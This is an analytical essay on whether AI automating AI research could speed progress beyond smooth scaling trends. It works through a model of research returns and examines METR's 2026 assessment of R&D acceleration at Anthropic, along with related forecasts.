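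This is the most important part of his case, but four months is only about one doubling on METR's trend, which is too short to establish a different rate. The mix of tasks may also have changed. As the AI improves, researchers may give it harder work that they used to do themselves, so its success rate at each task length could stay flat while its ability rose. They might also learn to avoid requests that tend to fail, which would make progress look too fast. Giving successive models the same sample of real tasks would settle this better than records of everyday use.

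METR's new tests support Naam's view that AI is weaker at work that is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these show limits on what AI can do now, but they are little help in predicting how smoothly it will improve. Small models also scored zero on arithmetic, and no one could tell from those scores when they would start to rise.

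## Can AI that does AI research break a smooth trend?

The last premise in the argument from scaling laws is that AI doesn't speed up the growth of its own inputs. AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. Better methods give better models, which can then do more of the work on the next models. But research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on which effect is larger.

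### A model of the loop

Suppose AI does all the research at a company whose stock of chips never changes. Let S be software efficiency, or how much the company gets out of each chip, and let R be the total research it has ever carried out. Doubling S lets the same chips do research twice as fast. The model has two parts:

S ∝ R^r and dR/dt ∝ S

The exponent r, called the returns to research, is how many times S doubles when R doubles once. Doubling the total research R multiplies S by 2.8 if r = 1.5 and by 1.6 if r = 0.7.

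To double S, the company has to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the research also goes twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. That factor is 1.35 at r = 0.7, 1 at r = 1, and 0.79 at r = 1.5. Progress therefore keeps speeding up if r is above 1, but slows down if r is below 1, even though AI does all the research.

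The table shows three such companies, each of which takes six months to complete its first doubling. If training compute is fixed, doubling S doubles effective compute, which cuts the reducible loss by about 10% at Hoffmann's exponent.

| Doublings of S | Reducible loss | Time at r = 0.7 | Time at r = 1 | Time at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 59% | 4.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
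| 10 | 34% | 27 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 20 | 12% | about 550 years | 10 years | 2.4 years |

All three companies have the same loss at the same effective compute, so a scaling plot doesn't show any difference between them. Yet one takes five centuries to make the same progress that another makes in under two and a half years. The scaling law is compatible with any value of r, so we can't use it to determine how fast takeoff will be.

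The difference would eventually show up in the dates, but not early on. After two doublings, the company with r = 1.5 is only about five weeks ahead of the one with r = 1, and METR's and Epoch's measurements are far too noisy to detect a gap that small.

### Smooth, explosive and possibly overtaken

The two parts of the model combine into dS/dt ∝ S^(2 − 1/r). At r = 1, this is ordinary exponential growth. For any r above 1, S would reach infinity at a finite date, as in Christiano's equation dx/dt = x². In the table's last column, infinitely many doublings would fit into 29 months. Some physical limit would stop the process first, but the model doesn't include one.

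This kind of growth is called hyperbolic. In Christiano's equation, the growth rate is 10% a year ten years before the end, 20% five years before and 100% one year before. An observer who tracked the growth rate as well as the level would therefore have some warning. This is how Christiano can expect both a gradual rise and an explosion.

Kosoy replies that there may be two hyperbolas, with the second overtaking the first. Suppose the current kind of AI follows Christiano's equation and has an ability of 0.1, so the equation reaches infinity in ten years. A rival design has an ability of only 0.02, but at any given level it improves itself ten times as fast. After four years, the current design is at 0.17 and the rival is at 0.10. The rival catches up about five months later. At 4.9 years it is five times as capable as the current design, and a month later about thirty times.

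In this example, the best available AI improves without a jump, but its growth rate rises from 18% to 180% a year at the crossing. Someone who had followed only the leading design would have expected another five and a half years of warning.

The example works only if the rival goes unnoticed while it is behind. Christiano would probably expect companies to notice a design that improves itself so quickly and invest in it well before it took the lead. That is plausible if many companies are looking for such designs, but less so if the rival is useless until late or its developer keeps it secret. The transformer shows that a design with a steeper curve can look worse than the incumbent in very small experiments, so Kosoy's scenario doesn't require anything unusual.

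### How large is r?

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency triples each year while inputs double, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that r may well be high enough for the feedback to overcome diminishing returns.

But part of the measured growth in efficiency may come from chips, because some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. If a company found it at a small scale and then built much bigger data centres, the full factor of 4 would be counted as software progress. During a software-driven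 explosion, compute would stay nearly constant and the company would get much less from an equally good discovery, so the estimate of r is too high.

The size of the overestimate depends on how the company measures its progress. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with three times as much. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. For a fairer test, the company could use the new algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the new ones are 2.5 times as efficient.

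On a logarithmic scale, the gain is about a quarter smaller in the fairer test, so r is about a quarter smaller too. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to 1.1, which still allows an explosion, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which rules one out.

Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithms every few months, which would make the correction even smaller. Both the old and the new algorithms would then include mixture-of-experts, so its growing advantage would cancel out of the comparison. The comparison would overstate only the gains from discoveries made in the last few months. He concludes that the effect probably wouldn't slow an explosion significantly, and asks companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

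That conclusion is reasonable for a company's internal records, but not for estimates from public data, which often compare algorithms many years apart. By the figures from Gundlach's work given earlier, holding compute constant reduces the yearly gain from about threefold to 1.9-fold. If research inputs doubled each year, r would then be 0.9 instead of 1.6. Outsiders therefore can't yet say with confidence whether r is above or below 1.

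### Do experiments need more chips?

The simple model assumes that research goes twice as fast when AI can do twice as much thinking. But researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes both people and AI, and R&D compute is what the company uses to test ideas. With R&D compute fixed, doubling labour speeds up progress by only 46%, and doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour.

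An explosion requires a higher r once the feedback model includes this weighting. Each doubling of S speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.55 instead of 2, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. Progress keeps accelerating only if r is above about 1.8. At r = 1.5, where the simple model explodes, each doubling takes 8% longer than the one before.

The formula may underestimate an AI that is good at research. Such an AI could choose its experiments better, and more efficient algorithms mean that many experiments need less compute, which has the same effect as owning more chips. This would bring the threshold back towards 1. But some ideas work only at large scale, and testing those would still require large runs.

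Work that AI can't do might also limit the pace. A comment on an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, considers the extreme case in which coding and other work must be done in fixed proportions. If researchers spent half their time on other work before AI arrived, even instant coding could at most double their output. A company that started with the same split and more than doubled its code output couldn't be facing such a strict limit, unless some of the extra code was useless. Another comment describes a milder problem, in which a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

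### METR looks inside Anthropic

Only the companies have the data to check most of this. The closest outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out of the eleven-week investigation mentioned earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal records on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

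METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times. This is the view of most of the METR staff on the project, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team.

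The main quantitative evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives the 1.9-fold speed-up reported earlier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

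METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and rarely contributes fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. As Christiano predicted, AI that helps somewhat has so far arrived before AI that can do the job alone.

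Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

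By Greenblatt's formula, progress would be almost four times as fast if labour really had become 12 times as productive, even with no extra R&D compute. METR found about a doubling. Either the employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or something other than labour slows the company more than the formula assumes.

METR's finding that no bottleneck stands in the way covers only the next twelve months. METR isn't confident in it, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

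### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it used that right to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and other developers could learn from them how to go faster.

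METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal. This is a bigger problem for the 80% figure than for the doubling, because public models give outsiders some way to check how fast Anthropic is improving but almost no way to check why.

METR gives reasons why its estimate of the acceleration might be too low or too high. It may be too low if METR gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen further, to the automation of more research tasks, or to cases where the index grew less than AI's effect on the real world. It may be too high because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, because factors other than AI contributed, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterward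 look like an acceleration.

### Is AI really the cause?

The blogger nostalgebraist develops that last possibility in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. When Epoch's index is broken down by company, the 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, at a different time, and the industry didn't speed up twice.

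AI coding assistants weren't good enough in 2024, so nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to them. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. nostalgebraist asks why the same change, arriving a year later, shouldn't explain Anthropic's acceleration.

This is a serious objection, and it fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. But METR's 80% applies to October 2026. For both the objection and that figure to be right, the effect of reinforcement learning would have had to fade during the year while help from AI replaced it. That could happen, since companies can multiply their reinforcement-learning compute quickly only while it is a small part of the total. But the fitted line has one slope from October 2025 onwards, so it can't show one cause replacing another. The evidence of such a change must be mostly in the part that Anthropic removed.

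The data may also contain a jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's chart and finds that a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits quite well. A larger model could have caused the jump, in which case help from AI would explain only the change in slope. The loop would then have started, but it would be weaker than one would infer from the 1.9.

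Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disagrees about how much each cause contributed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, but companies also use chips to test ideas. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a similar finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

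Progress that depended on buying extra chips shouldn't count when predicting an explosion driven by software alone, because such an explosion has to keep going without more chips. If AI made the extra chips worth buying, it is still fair to say that AI caused the progress they brought over the past year.

Even if AI caused the whole doubling, that wouldn't show that r is above 1. Suppose AI assistance doubled a company's research output and then stopped improving, while everything else kept growing as before. Software progress would be twice as fast at first, then drift back to its old rate as the larger research effort used up ideas faster. This happens at any value of r, so a year of doubled progress is compatible with both an explosion and a temporary boost. A better test would be whether the pace keeps rising in a period when R&D compute barely grows.

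### What Anthropic had said before

METR's finding goes further than Anthropic's earlier public statements, though Anthropic's estimates were already rising. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In the card for Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7 times, close to METR's 1.9.

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about this risk. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it poor evidence. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR's later findings suggest that this was a good criticism, since Anthropic's researchers still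 direct the work.

Anthropic's August risk report did better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic and METR had access to much of the same data and still couldn't settle whether the threshold had been crossed. A gradual rise can make a threshold hard to use, because no single model clearly crosses it.

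### A forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

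Their main reason is METR's estimate. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That speed-up is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of forecasting the superhuman researcher.

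| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

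The simple extrapolations mostly don't account for AI speeding up its own progress, so they can give a date in 2027 without an intelligence explosion. The forecast therefore depends less on r than its subtitle about an intelligence explosion might suggest. The full model does include this feedback. Requiring it also to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May makes its forecast later, because many of the earliest runs had assumed faster growth.

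The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several start from Anthropic's data or its employees' reports, and METR's report was the biggest single influence on the group's views. The full model also gave less than a 4% chance to the outcome that METR's estimate suggests occurred, so either the model or the measurement was wrong. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate treats the error as mostly the model's. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusion.

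The way the acceleration was measured could easily explain part of the surprise. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, it has raised the pace to less than 1.45 times its old level. The estimate that includes other companies' models puts the total acceleration at 1.4-fold, and if AI's share of that is METR's 80%, AI has raised the pace to only about 1.3 times its old level. A forecast based on either figure would still be earlier than the August one, but probably by a smaller margin.
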